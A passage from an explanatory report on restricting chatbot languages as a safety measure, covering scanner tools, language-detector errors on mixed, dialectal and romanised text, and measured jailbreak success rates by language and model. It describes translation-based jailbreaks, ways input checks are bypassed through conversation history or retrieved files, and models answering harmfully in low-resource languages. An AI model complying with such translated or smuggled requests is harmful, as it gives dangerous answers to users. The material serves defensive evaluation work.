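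Sentence mode labels the Swahili sentence separately. Protect AI added this mode for better accuracy and warned that it is slower. If one sentence in an unlisted language is enough to block a message, the scanner also blocks harmless messages that mix languages. For example, the mother in Miami might write to the clinic in English but copy one line from a French medicine label. The scanner would block her message, even though the chat model could probably handle it well.

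Long messages are also a problem because detectors can process only a limited amount of text at once. Hugging Face's sample code for the detector cuts off anything beyond the limit, so an operator who copied it would leave the end of a long message unchecked. F5's software avoids this by splitting text into chunks, 128 tokens long by default, and classifying each one.

### What happens to a language without a label

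LLM Guard's detector has no label for Zulu and none for "another language". Its 20 scores always add up to 1, so Zulu text must receive scores for languages it isn't in. Suppose the list contains only English and Spanish and the threshold is 0.6. The result depends on how the scores happen to fall, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Highest score for a Zulu message | What the scanner does |
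|---|---|
| Swahili, 0.85 | Rejects it, because Swahili is not on the list |
| Swahili, 0.40 | Accepts it, because no language reaches the threshold |
| English, 0.75 | Accepts it as English |

The scanner therefore stops Zulu only when the detector confidently mistakes it for another unlisted language. Swahili is a plausible mistake because the two languages are related, but only a test would show how often the detector makes it. Hugging Face reports 99.6 percent accuracy for the detector, but this was measured on 10,000 texts that were all in the 20 languages, so it provides no evidence about Zulu.

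Haitian Creole takes most of its vocabulary from French, so the detector might well label it French. The clinic would then block Creole only because French was missing from its list. If the clinic later added French, it could also start accepting Creole, even though no one had decided to allow it or tested the model in it.

Some detectors have a label for languages they don't recognise. expert.ai's product can return "other" for any language outside the operator's chosen set, and this option is on by default. The codes the company lists include Haitian Creole but not Zulu or Hausa. The product could therefore label a Zulu message "other", and the operator could treat that message as unlisted. The operator would still need to test this with real Zulu text, because the detector may label it as one of the languages it supports instead.

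### Adding a hint instead of blocking

Some tools described as enforcing a language do not block anything. The Language Validator from NeuralTrust, an AI security company, uses Google's translation service to detect the language of a request. If the request is not in the operator's chosen language, the validator adds a line to the prompt asking the model to respond in that language. The model still receives the original message, even if detection fails.

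Restricting only the language of the replies may be enough for a company that wants its chatbot to answer in English for consistency or so that staff can read the replies. But it does not prevent a translation attack, because the harmful request still reaches the model in a language where refusals may be weaker. If the model complies, the attacker gets the answer in English and doesn't have to translate it.

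### Restrictions written into documents

A developer can also restrict languages in a model's documentation without building a check. Meta does this for Llama 4, which has 12 supported languages, and Llama 3.1, which has eight (English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai), according to the model card NVIDIA hosts.

These limits do not change how the model behaves. If someone downloads Llama 3.1 and writes to it in Zulu, the model will still try to answer. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the company has no access to what people type into a downloaded model unless they send or publish it, so Meta cannot monitor this use either. The document mainly makes operators responsible for any language they add.

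An operator can enforce the written limit with an allowlist. Meta's guide for Llama 3.1 calls language filters "a good practice" for keeping users away from unsupported languages. The guide also says that blocking inputs has drawbacks for users, and advises operators to weigh these against the safety benefit until better solutions exist.

The detector must be able to recognise every language on the allowlist. LLM Guard's detector has labels for all eight Llama 3.1 languages, but it lacks labels for Indonesian and Tagalog, which are among the 12 Llama 4 languages. If an operator copied the Llama 4 list into LLM Guard, the scanner could still label Indonesian or Tagalog text as another language and reject it.

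### The languages that safeguards cover

An operator may also limit languages because its content filters work in only some of them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a set of filters called Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that the guardrails "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported" and strongly recommends testing each intended language. This does not mean that the filters block unsupported languages, so an operator that wants to keep out text its filters cannot handle needs a separate language check.

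AWS has tuned and tested the models behind a filter for some supported languages, and has only tested them for others. The AWS page gives no error rates, so a language marked as supported may still have weaker protection than English.

Coverage also depends on which filter the operator uses. Content filters detect harms such as hate, violence and misconduct, as well as attempts to manipulate the model. Denied topics are subjects the operator describes for the chatbot to avoid. In the Standard tier, the language list for content filters has 84 entries and the list for denied topics has 100, counting different scripts of one language separately. The 16 extra entries include Zulu, Hausa and Scottish Gaelic. A clinic could therefore use denied topics, which AWS has tested in Zulu, to forbid a particular subject in that language, but it could not rely on the content filter for violence.

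Another of the extra entries is Hindi in Latin script. This is romanised text, which uses Latin letters instead of the language's usual script. AWS has tuned its content filters for Hindi, but the list does not include romanised Hindi.

The table compares the coverage of several layers that an operator might combine. "Tuned" means both tuned and tested.

| Language | Llama 3.1 support | Label in LLM Guard's detector | Amazon content filters | Amazon denied topics | Amazon sensitive information filters |
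|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Hindi | Yes | Yes | Tuned | Tuned | Tuned |
| Swahili | No | Yes | Tested | Tested | No |
| Haitian Creole | No | No | Tested | Tested | No |
| Zulu, Hausa, Scottish Gaelic | No | No | No | Tested | No |

An operator that depends on several layers of protection can safely accept only the languages that all of them cover, unless another safeguard fills the gap. For example, the content filters cover Haitian Creole, but the sensitive information filters, which can mask names, addresses and other personal details, do not. If a clinic relied on the sensitive information filters to keep patients' details out of its records, accepting Creole would create a privacy problem.

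The Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish for its content filters, denied topics, word filters, and the checks that compare an answer with its source documents.

These lists change over time. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (June 2025) introduced the Standard tier with support for up to 60 languages, fewer than its content filters cover now. An operator that based its allowlist on that announcement and never updated it may be blocking people whose languages the filters now cover.

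### Where to place the check

A chatbot handles text from sources other than the user's message. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five points where a service can apply checks: the user's input, documents it retrieves, the flow of the conversation, calls to outside tools, and the model's output. Checks on input and output are the most common.

Checking the input keeps the model from processing an unlisted language, and it can save money. According to AWS, an operator does not pay for the chat model if a guardrail blocks the user's message, but does pay if the guardrail blocks the answer, because the model has already generated it.

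A language check on the input lets through an English message that asks for an answer in Zulu. It may also miss text in an uploaded file or a web page that the chatbot retrieves, where an attacker can plant instructions for the model in any language.

A language check can also miss text in earlier messages. The Javelin check in LiteLLM examines only the last message, and Mastra can be set to do the same to keep costs from rising as a conversation grows. Suppose the check rejects a question in Hindi, but the application leaves it in the conversation history. The user then writes in English, "Please answer my last question." The new message passes, and the model receives the Hindi question along with it.

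An output check can catch the requested Zulu answer if the detector recognises Zulu as unlisted. The output version of Protect AI's *Language Scanner* uses the same detector and the same rule for uncertain text as the input version, so it could miss Zulu in the same way. A check on output alone would also pass a harmful English answer to a request in an unlisted language. This could happen in practice, since one model in the safety institutes' joint exercise replied in English to more than three quarters of the Telugu requests.

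Protect AI's LanguageSame Scanner would flag those replies because it checks whether the prompt and the answer are in the same language. But it does not enforce an allowlist, so a harmful request in Swahili with a harmful answer in Swahili would pass.

Other output tools try to correct the language. Guardrails AI's *Correct Language* describes a validator that tries to translate an answer into the expected language. This could help a customer of an English-language service who would otherwise get a reply in German. Translation doesn't remove harmful content, so a dangerous dose in the original answer would still appear in the English version.

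Translation requests are difficult for all these placements. A nurse at the Miami clinic might paste a patient's note written in Haitian Creole and ask, in English, what it means. An input check that examines the note may block the request. If she asks the chatbot to translate an English appointment reminder into Creole, the input passes, but an output check may block the result. LanguageSame would flag both translations if its detector labeled the two languages differently.

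An operator can exempt some text from a check. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how developers can mark the user's own input so that the filters evaluate only that part and skip search results and conversation history. A language check built the same way could examine the nurse's English instruction and ignore the note she wants translated. But the chat model would still process the note, so an attacker could put a harmful request in the exempt text and ask in English for an answer.

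## How language detectors misread mixed, dialectal and romanised text

Language detectors make few mistakes on edited text of a sentence or more, but many more on short messages, dialect, romanised text and sentences that mix languages, all of which are common in chat. A language restriction that relies on a detector will therefore most often wrongly reject messages from people who write differently from the detector's training text.

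### How a detector scores a message

Several leading detectors run on fastText, a free program for sorting text into categories. They include GlotLID, which covers about 2,000 languages, and OpenLID, which covers about 200. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, set out how the program works:

1. It splits the message into words at the spaces, and splits each word into short, overlapping runs of characters. "Friday" contains "Fr", "rid", "iday" and several more.
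2. Each run has a vector, a list of numbers that the program learned from labeled text. The program adds up the vectors of a word's runs to get a vector for the word. Common words also have a vector of their own, which goes into the sum.
3. It averages the word vectors to get one vector for the whole message.
4. It compares this vector with one for each language, which gives a raw number per language.
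5. It converts the raw numbers into scores that add up to 1.

For a message of T words with vectors e₁ to e_T, the raw number for language i is

zᵢ = bᵢ · (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) ÷ T

where bᵢ is the vector for the language, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A message's raw number for a language is therefore the average of its words' raw numbers for that language.

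The detector measures how closely the character sequences and common words in a message resemble those in its training text for each language, and doesn't check grammar or meaning.

### Why one label cannot describe a mixed sentence

Suppose a patient writes to the Miami clinic, "Necesito un appointment el Friday" (I need an appointment on Friday). To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses invented raw numbers and a detector that covers only English and Spanish.

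| Word | Raw number, Spanish | Raw number, English |
|---|---|---|
| Necesito | 6 | 0 |
| un | 3 | 0 |
| appointment | 0 | 7 |
| el | 3 | 0 |
| Friday | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The averages convert to scores of 0.55 for English and 0.45 for Spanish. With a threshold of 0.6, the message counts as uncertain, so a system that rejects uncertain text will block it even though every word is in a language the clinic accepts.

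Changing a single word can also change the label. If the patient writes "viernes" instead of "Friday", and the new word has the same raw numbers as "Necesito", Spanish scores 0.90. An English-only service with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the message with "Friday" and reject the one with "viernes", although both ask for the same thing.

The clinic could avoid the first problem by adding up the scores of all its accepted languages before applying the threshold. The total here is 1, so the message passes. This works less well with a real detector, because a mixture of two languages can resemble a third.

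*A Survey of Code-switched Arabic NLP* (Hamed, Sabty and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the different ways Arabic speakers mix languages. One person writes a sentence in Arabic and the next in English. Another starts an Arabic sentence with "Okay". A third attaches Arabic prefixes to the English words "evaluate" and "models", so that one word contains two languages. Checking a message sentence by sentence, as LLM Guard can, separates the languages only in the first case.

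### Short messages and names

A short message contains few character sequences, so one unusual word can decide the result. Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID gave the correct language an average score of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for single words. GlotLID labeled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian.

Van der Goot (2025), in *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification*, compared five types of detector on texts of different lengths. With 1,000 training examples per language, about 100 characters was enough for robust identification. That is roughly 17 English words, and many chatbot users send shorter replies. If a clinic's chatbot asks when a fever began, the patient may type only "since yesterday". An operator can give the detector more text by checking the person's recent messages together.

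The kind of text affected the detectors' accuracy more than its length did. They had the most trouble with text unlike their training data, such as social media posts when they had been trained on religious books. According to van der Goot's slides on the same work, larger models did better on familiar text, while smaller ones held up better on unfamiliar text. A high score on the developer's own test is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a clinic's chat messages.

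Names are difficult for language detectors because they look much the same in many languages. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) lists some of GlotLID's mistakes on web pages. GlotLID labeled a line of English tags naming Liverpool and Real Madrid as Banjar, a language of Borneo. It labeled the English title of a piano quartet by Gabriel Fauré as Afrikaans, and a citation of a boxing website as Scots. A message to a clinic that is mostly a doctor's name and a drug's brand name could cause the same kind of error.

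A detector that has only language labels will also assign one to computer code and broken characters. One large collection of web text had so much of this material labelled as Ligurian, a language of northern Italy, that its developers called the label a "trash bin". *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) added a separate label for text that isn't in any language.

### Misspellings and romanised text

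Unusual spelling makes language detectors moderately less accurate, while a change of script can leave them unable to recognise a language. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) tested four detectors on text they had altered in several ways. They measured the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of texts given a language's label that are in that language) and recall (the share of texts in a language that receive its label).

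F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect F1 score is 1, or 100 on the scale some researchers use. For an allowlist, the recall of each accepted language matters most. If recall is 0.94, the detector mislabels 6 percent of messages in that language, and the allowlist blocks the ones labelled as a language it doesn't accept.

Removing the accents from Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese left most F1 scores above 0.80. Replacing letters with similar-looking digits, as in "n00b", left them above 0.70. But putting a space between all the letters of an English text reduced F1 to zero for three detectors and to 0.12 for the fourth, because the spaces break up the character sequences the detectors rely on.

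Tichý and Libovický also converted Bulgarian, Macedonian, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian from Cyrillic into Latin letters. The original fastText detector, OpenLID and GlotLID scored zero on all five because they had learned to associate these languages with Cyrillic. The fourth detector, Google's GCLD3, scored 0.76 for Russian and 0.68 for Bulgarian but failed on Macedonian and Serbian. A program converted the text by fixed rules, but people romanise in many different ways, so results on real messages may differ.

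Romanised text is often mixed with English. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017), in *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification*, examined 909 tweets that their own detector had mislabeled. In 328 (36 percent), the detector had labeled Hindi, Urdu, Tagalog, Telugu or Punjabi as English because the writer had used Latin letters or mixed in English words. One writer, for example, combined "dont wory" with romanised Hindi.

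An English-only service would let that tweet through. A service that accepted Hindi might reject romanised Hindi from its intended users if its detector recognised only Hindi's usual script. An allowlist is therefore incomplete unless it lists the scripts in which the detector recognises each language.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that putting non-standard text in lower case and removing digits and symbols improved language detection. But people who write Arabic in Latin letters also use numerals for some Arabic sounds, so removing digits would delete parts of their words and can make detection worse.

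### Close relatives and creoles

Some sentences are correct in two languages, so no detector can reliably choose one language over the other. Tichý and Libovický collected sentences that native speakers or advanced students had judged valid in both languages of a pair. OpenLID labeled 91 percent of the Czech–Slovak sentences as Czech, and GlotLID labeled 83 percent as Czech, while the original fastText detector labeled 62 percent as Slovak. GlotLID labeled 97 percent of the Portuguese–Galician sentences as Portuguese. A service that accepted Galician but not Portuguese could block a large share of its Galician speakers' simplest sentences.

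Malay and Indonesian are similarly close. When volunteers labeled web pages for Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, some marked lines as Malay that others marked as Indonesian. The researchers could not settle which was right and kept both labels. An operator that lists Indonesian but not Malay relies on its software to make a distinction that people could not always make.

Jurgens and colleagues found that confusion between closely related languages caused 41 percent of their detector's errors, more than any other source. The detector labelled 177 Bosnian tweets as Croatian, including a recipe title for chocolate biscuits that would be the same in both languages. In a newer test by Fedorova and colleagues on sentences from parliamentary debates, OpenLID-v3 recognised 79 percent of the Croatian sentences, 54 percent of the Serbian ones in Latin letters and 48 percent of the Bosnian ones. Accepting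 all three languages prevents many false rejections, because mistaking one for another no longer causes a rejection, but this is suitable only if the model is safe enough in each.

Better training can help detectors separate some closely related languages, but not when a sentence is correct in both. OpenLID-v2 was trained on Serbian only in Cyrillic, so it labelled Serbian in Latin script as Bosnian or Croatian. When people inspected the web text it had collected as Bosnian, half was Serbian. Fedorova and colleagues added Latin-script Serbian to the training text, and OpenLID-v3 could recognise it. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) reports that a purpose-built detector can distinguish the varieties of Romansh, a language spoken by about 40,000 people in Switzerland.

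Creoles cause a similar problem because they share much of their vocabulary with a larger language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a popular detector, langid.py, to remove stray English lines from their collection. They had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, because the detector mistook too much of it for English. Detectors can also mistake English for a creole. Radoła and colleagues tried one method that detected Papiamento, a Portuguese-based Caribbean creole, in an English sentence. CommonLID contains four French-based creoles but not Haitian Creole, so the Miami clinic would have to run its own test.

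### Scores on web pages and tweets

Detectors score much lower on ordinary web pages than on the clean text their developers usually test them on. For CommonLID, more than 80 volunteers labeled 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages and language varieties. The table gives each detector's average F1 score, out of 100, for only the languages it covers.

| Detector | Clean translated sentences | Web text |
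|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 |

These averages give every language the same weight, even though Uzbek has 43,189 lines and Polish has one. They show that detectors do badly on many languages, but they don't estimate how often detectors would fail on an English or Spanish message. The volunteers also worked on text that existing detectors had selected, so text that all of those detectors missed was unlikely to enter the collection.

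Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also tested GPT-5, an OpenAI chat model since replaced by stronger ones, on language identification. On a smaller sample covering 76 widely supported languages, it scored 91.8, close to GlotLID's 93.5. On African languages, it scored 66.6, compared with GlotLID's 90.6. Using a general chat model as the detector would therefore have made the check more expensive and, for many African languages, much less accurate.

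*DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) compared eight detectors on five kinds of text: formal text (professional translations), children's stories, sentences that volunteers read aloud for a speech collection, a varied set of translations into less common languages, and tweets. The table again shows F1 only for the languages each detector supports.

| Detector | Formal | Stories | Read aloud | Varied translations | Tweets |
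|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD3 | 95.5 | 85.4 | 92.7 | 84.1 | 64.4 |
| LangDetect | 99.7 | 97.8 | 92.5 | 84.4 | 75.7 |
| Franc | 82.9 | 82.4 | 61.9 | 76.0 | 30.5 |
| langid.py | 91.4 | 85.4 | 90.7 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| fastText | 93.3 | 90.3 | 70.9 | 54.7 | 71.1 |
| OpenLID | 92.7 | 95.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 67.2 |
| ConLID | 95.5 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 86.2 | 60.5 |
| GlotLID | 95.7 | 95.4 | 90.9 | 87.1 | 71.8 |

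Every detector did worse on tweets than on formal text, and seven of the eight lost more than 20 points. The tweets cover only a few languages, including Galician, so part of the drop may come from detectors confusing closely related languages. Still, chat messages are more like tweets than professional translations, so an operator should expect results closer to those on the right-hand side of the table.

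Ojo and colleagues put more emphasis on scores that count unsupported languages as failures. On that measure, GlotLID's score fell from 93.3 on formal text to 64.6 on the varied translations. On supported languages alone, it fell only from 95.7 to 87.1, so most of the larger drop came from languages GlotLID doesn't support. That gap in coverage matters less to an operator who accepts only languages that GlotLID supports.

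#### Scores on mixed sentences

DIVERS-Bench also includes real sentences that mix two languages, covering ten language pairs. Nine pairs combine English with German, Hindi, Chinese, Tamil, Malayalam, Indonesian, Turkish, Egyptian Arabic or Algerian Arabic, and the tenth is Basque and Spanish. Ojo and colleagues took each detector's two highest-scoring labels and counted how often both were correct.

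OpenLID had the best result, 16.0 percent on Basque and Spanish. GlotLID reached 10.1 percent on English and Indonesian and 6.3 percent on English and German. Most other results were close to zero, and the best for English and Hindi was 0.4 percent. The detectors found only one of the two languages in roughly half the sentences.

If a service accepts both languages in a mixed message and checks only the detector's top label, the message will pass when that label is either language. Radoła and colleagues report that, in a different collection of eight language pairs, GlotLID's top label was one of the two languages 87 percent of the time and a third language the other 13 percent. A service that accepted only the two languages people were using would therefore have rejected about one mixed message in eight, even without a confidence threshold.

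### What the 2026 work on mixed text improves

In September 2026, Radoła and colleagues published an improvement on MaskLID, a 2024 method for finding more than one language in a sentence. MaskLID first identifies the main language, then removes the words that could plausibly belong to it and runs the detector again on the rest. If enough text remains, it reports a second language.

This depends on reliable scores for single words, which GlotLID does not provide. Radoła and colleagues therefore trained a new detector, LiteLID, on single words as well as sentences, for 125 languages in Latin script, including romanised Hindi and Nepali. They also replaced MaskLID's step-by-step removal with a calculation that considers all the words together. It looks for the assignment of words to languages with the highest total score, after subtracting a penalty for each language used. The penalty is there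 to stop it from finding a second language everywhere.

The table shows how often each method found exactly the right set of languages. The overall figure gives equal weight to mixed and single-language text.

| Method | Mixed | Single-language | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID with MaskLID | 29% | 80% | 54% |
| LiteLID with MaskLID | 39% | 94% | 67% |
| LiteLID with the new calculation | 54% | 88% | 71% |

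Most of the overall gain came from the new detector. The new calculation found many more mixed sentences but made more mistakes on single-language ones, which are far more common in most services. Jurgens and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.5 percent of tweets mix languages. At that rate, LiteLID with MaskLID would be right about 92 percent of the time and the new calculation about 87 percent. An operator whose users rarely mix languages would do better with LiteLID and MaskLID, the simpler method.

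The new calculation is also slow. It took about 25 seconds to process 80 sentences on a desktop computer, or 0.3 seconds each. GlotLID alone handled about 3,000 sentences a second in tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, on a different machine. A delay of 0.3 seconds per message would be acceptable in a chatbot, but a busy service would need much more computing power. Running the slow method only on messages that the ordinary detector would reject would reduce the computing power needed.

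### Dialect

A person can write entirely in an accepted language and still fail the check because the detector was trained on a different variety of it. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, studied this with American tweets from 2013. They used census data on where people tweeted to find word patterns associated with African American and with white neighbourhoods. They then ran four detectors on 10,000 tweets strongly associated with each group, split equally among four length ranges. Nearly all the tweets were in English, so any other label was almost always an error.

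| Detector | African American, up to 5 words | White, up to 5 words | African American, over 15 words | White, over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 32.0% | 29.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| IBM Watson | 37.2% | 22.1% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 12.4% | 5.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Twitter's own | 46.0% | 26.3% | 1.5% | 4.9% |

The figures are the shares of tweets that the detector did not label as English. The detectors often failed on short tweets from both groups, and the gap between the groups was usually widest on those tweets. About 42 percent of the African American-associated tweets in the wider collection had five words or fewer, so the worst rates applied to a large share of ordinary use. On longer tweets the gaps were small, and Twitter's detector did better on the African American group.

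A stricter confidence threshold would not have caught all these errors. The tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" uses "den" for "then" and "finna" for "about to". Langid.py labeled it Danish with more than 99.9 percent confidence.

Jurgens and colleagues found a similar pattern between countries in 984,000 tweets containing health-related words, collected from cities in 25 countries with English-speaking populations. In a sample they checked by hand, 99.4 percent were in English. Two common detectors, langid.py and CLD2, recognised a smaller share of the English tweets from countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. The detectors were thus less likely to recognise health questions as English when they were written in Nigerian or Indian English than in British English.

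Their own detector, EquiLID, narrowed this gap, mainly because of how they chose its training text. They looked for people who had posted at least 20 tweets, 95 percent of them apparently in one language, and assumed that the rest were in that language too. Existing detectors had given another label to 9.4 percent of these people's tweets, and a check of 500 showed that nearly all those labels were wrong. Jurgens and colleagues trained EquiLID on the corrected labels, along with text from slang websites and African American English, which raised recall for English by 23.9 percent in Nigeria and 17.4 percent in India. In *A Dataset and Classifier for Recognizing Social Media English*, Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2017) combined an ordinary detector with their model of how different groups write. The combination also found more English tweets, with almost no loss of precision.

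These rates are from 2017 and do not describe current versions of the commercial services. The newer tests, CommonLID and DIVERS-Bench, do not report dialects of English separately, so they cannot show whether the gap has closed. GlotLID labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian, which suggests that short, informal English is still a problem.

Newer evidence comes from Arabic, whose spoken varieties differ considerably from the formal written language. More than half of the labelling disagreements among CommonLID volunteers were about which variety of Arabic a line was in. Hamed and colleagues note that a sentence can be acceptable in several varieties at once. Fedorova and colleagues merged eight Arabic dialects under one label in OpenLID-v3. If a detector keeps the dialects separate, an operator who lists only Modern Standard Arabic could unintentionally reject people writing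 in Egyptian Arabic.

### False rejections in a million messages

Even a small error rate produces many false rejections when nearly everyone writes in an accepted language. Suppose an English-only service receives 1,000,000 messages, 990,000 of them in English. A tenth of the English messages are dialectal or include some words from another language. The filter wrongly rejects 6 percent of these and 0.5 percent of the other English messages, and it correctly rejects 95 percent of the non-English ones. The numbers are invented, but the two error rates for English are not far from those of langid.py on longer tweets.

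| Group | Messages | Share rejected | Number rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialectal or mixed English | 99,000 | 6% | 5,940 |
| Other English | 891,000 | 0.5% | 4,455 |
| Not English | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 |

The filter rejects 10,395 English messages and 9,500 others, so more than half of the messages it blocks are in English. Yet a vendor could truthfully advertise that the filter makes the right decision on 98.9 percent of all messages. Dialectal and mixed messages are 10 percent of the English total but account for 57 percent of the false rejections.

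The result depends heavily on how many messages are in other languages. If 300,000 of the million were not in English and the error rates stayed the same, the filter would reject 7,350 English messages and 285,000 others, so only 2.5 percent of the blocked messages would be mistakes. Fedorova and colleagues cite a real case of the same effect from a 2020 study by Caswell and colleagues. A detector with a median F1 of 98 percent on test data had a median precision of only 5 percent when the researchers used it to collect text in many languages from the web. Most of those languages are so rare online that mislabeled text from common languages far outnumbered the text actually written in them.

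People usually send more than one message. If errors are independent, someone with a 6 percent chance of rejection per message has a 46 percent chance of at least one rejection in ten messages. Someone with a 0.5 percent chance per message has a 5 percent chance of at least one. In practice the errors cluster, because a person who uses a spelling the detector misreads will probably use it again.

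A general accuracy test can easily miss the problem. A random sample of 1,000 messages from this service would include about 99 in dialectal or mixed English, and the filter would reject about six of them, too few to measure the rejection rate precisely. With a separate sample of 500 such messages, the operator could expect about 30 rejections and a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

### Moving the threshold

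If the filter lets uncertain text pass, raising the threshold makes it wrongly reject fewer messages but miss more messages in unlisted languages. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows use invented rates for a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Dialectal or mixed English rejected | Other English rejected | All false rejections | Non-English messages missed | Dialectal or mixed share of false rejections |
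|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 1% | 18,810 | 200 | 53% |
| Middle | 6% | 0.5% | 10,395 | 500 | 57% |
| High | 3% | 0.1% | 3,861 | 2,000 | 77% |

Raising the threshold from low to middle lets through 8,415 more English messages and 300 more in other languages. Raising it from middle to high lets through another 6,534 English messages and 1,500 in other languages. The first change therefore lets through 28 additional English messages for each additional non-English one, and the second about four. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the additional non-English messages are likely to be.

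In this example, the high threshold produces the fewest false rejections in every group, but dialectal and mixed messages make up a larger share of those that remain. This would happen if the detector assigned low confidence to most of the ordinary English it mislabeled but high confidence to some of the dialect it mislabeled, as langid.py did with the tweet it labeled Danish. No practical threshold would remove these high-confidence errors.

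The operator could also require two detectors to agree on an unlisted language before rejecting a message. Fedorova and colleagues combined OpenLID-v3 with GlotLID and got the lowest rate of wrong labels on three general tests, but the pair recognised far less text in low-resource languages. On tweets in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, the two detectors never agreed, so a filter that required them to agree on one of those languages would have let every tweet through.

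## How much misuse a restriction prevents

A language restriction blocks attackers who choose a language hoping the model will refuse less often. It also blocks people who write in their own language and might get an unsafe answer by accident. Deng and colleagues, who introduced the MultiJail test set in 2023, called these the intentional and unintentional scenarios and measured both. A restriction is more effective in the unintentional scenario, because an attacker who used a translation program to write in Zulu can switch to English.

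### Harmful answers by accident

Deng and colleagues give an example in which someone asks ChatGPT how to hide self-harm. ChatGPT answered safely in English and Chinese but tended to answer unsafely in Thai and Swahili. Across their test set, GPT-4 answered harmfully about 1 percent of the time in English and 12.7 percent in Bengali.

A person who speaks only Bengali can't switch to English, so the English rate makes no difference to her. For people like her, the restriction prevents this many harmful answers:

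harmful answers prevented = sensitive questions in unlisted languages × share answered harmfully

Suppose a service built on that version of GPT-4 receives 10,000 messages a year in Bengali, and 100 of them concern a subject where a bad answer could hurt someone. If 12.7 percent of those 100 would get a harmful answer, blocking Bengali prevents about 13 harmful answers a year and leaves the other 9,987 messages unanswered.

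The real number would probably be lower. Deng and colleagues took most of their requests from conversations in which testers were trying to provoke harmful answers, and safer models have since replaced GPT-4. The restriction also prevents nothing if the person takes her question to another chatbot with the same weakness. On the other hand, their test left out ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong dose in reply to a harmless question.

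### The benefit against deliberate misuse

Someone who picks a language to get around refusals will pick the one that works best. Without a restriction, that is the language with the highest attack success rate of all. With one, it is the accepted language with the highest rate. The benefit of the restriction is the difference:

benefit = highest rate in any language − highest rate in an accepted language

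The result is in percentage points and can't be negative. Adding a language to the allowlist either lowers the benefit or leaves it unchanged.

The long conversations that Marx and Dunaiski tested give contrasting results for an English-only rule.

| Model | Highest rate in any language | Rate in English | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.0% (Afrikaans) | 52.7% | 7.3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.6% (English) | 83.6% | None |

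With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a capable attacker would still succeed in more than half of conversations if the operator blocked every language except English. With GPT-4o-mini, blocking Afrikaans would not help, because attacks succeeded more often in English than in Afrikaans (78.2 percent).

The 7.3-point gap is four conversations out of 55. A gap that small can arise by chance, and the formula makes this more likely because it uses the highest rate. If a model's true rate were 60 percent in each of five languages, and researchers tried a different set of 55 conversations in each, the highest of the five measured rates would average nearly 8 points above the English rate. Marx and Dunaiski used the same conversations in every language, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

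When native speakers continued the conversations themselves, the benefit was 27.0 points with Gemini, 6.3 with GPT-4o and zero with Grok. These figures are even less certain because the English speakers held only 13 conversations with each model.

#### What the 2023 results would have implied

The same formula gives a far larger benefit for the 2023 version of GPT-4. Yong, Menghini and Bach recorded a success rate of 53.1 percent in Zulu and 1.0 percent in English, so the benefit of an English-only rule would have been 52 percentage points. Against someone who tried all four low-resource languages in the study, it would have been 78 points.

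Both figures are for an attacker who only translates. Yong and colleagues also tried a jailbreak prompt that was circulating online. In English, it succeeded 55.8 percent of the time, slightly more often than translation into Zulu alone. Someone who had that prompt would have lost little if OpenAI had blocked Zulu.

Language still made some difference when an attacker also used a jailbreak prompt. Deng and colleagues added the same jailbreak prompt to requests in ten languages. GPT-4 answered harmfully 28.3 percent of the time in English and 40.7 percent of the time on average in the other nine, a difference of about 12 percentage points.

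Restricting languages has a much smaller benefit against plain translated requests on newer commercial models. In Marx and Dunaiski's single-message test, six of the seven models had rates of 10 percent or less in every language, so a restriction could lower their rates by at most 10 percentage points.

### Why the benefit differs so much between models

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages with 200 harmful requests, each sent plainly and in two disguised forms that other researchers had published. The table applies the benefit formula to the results. "Any form" means the attacker uses whichever of the three versions works best in each language. All figures are percentage points.

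| Model | Plain requests, English only | Any form, English only | Any form, with Spanish, German and Chinese also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.0 | 25.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 41.5 | 2.5 |

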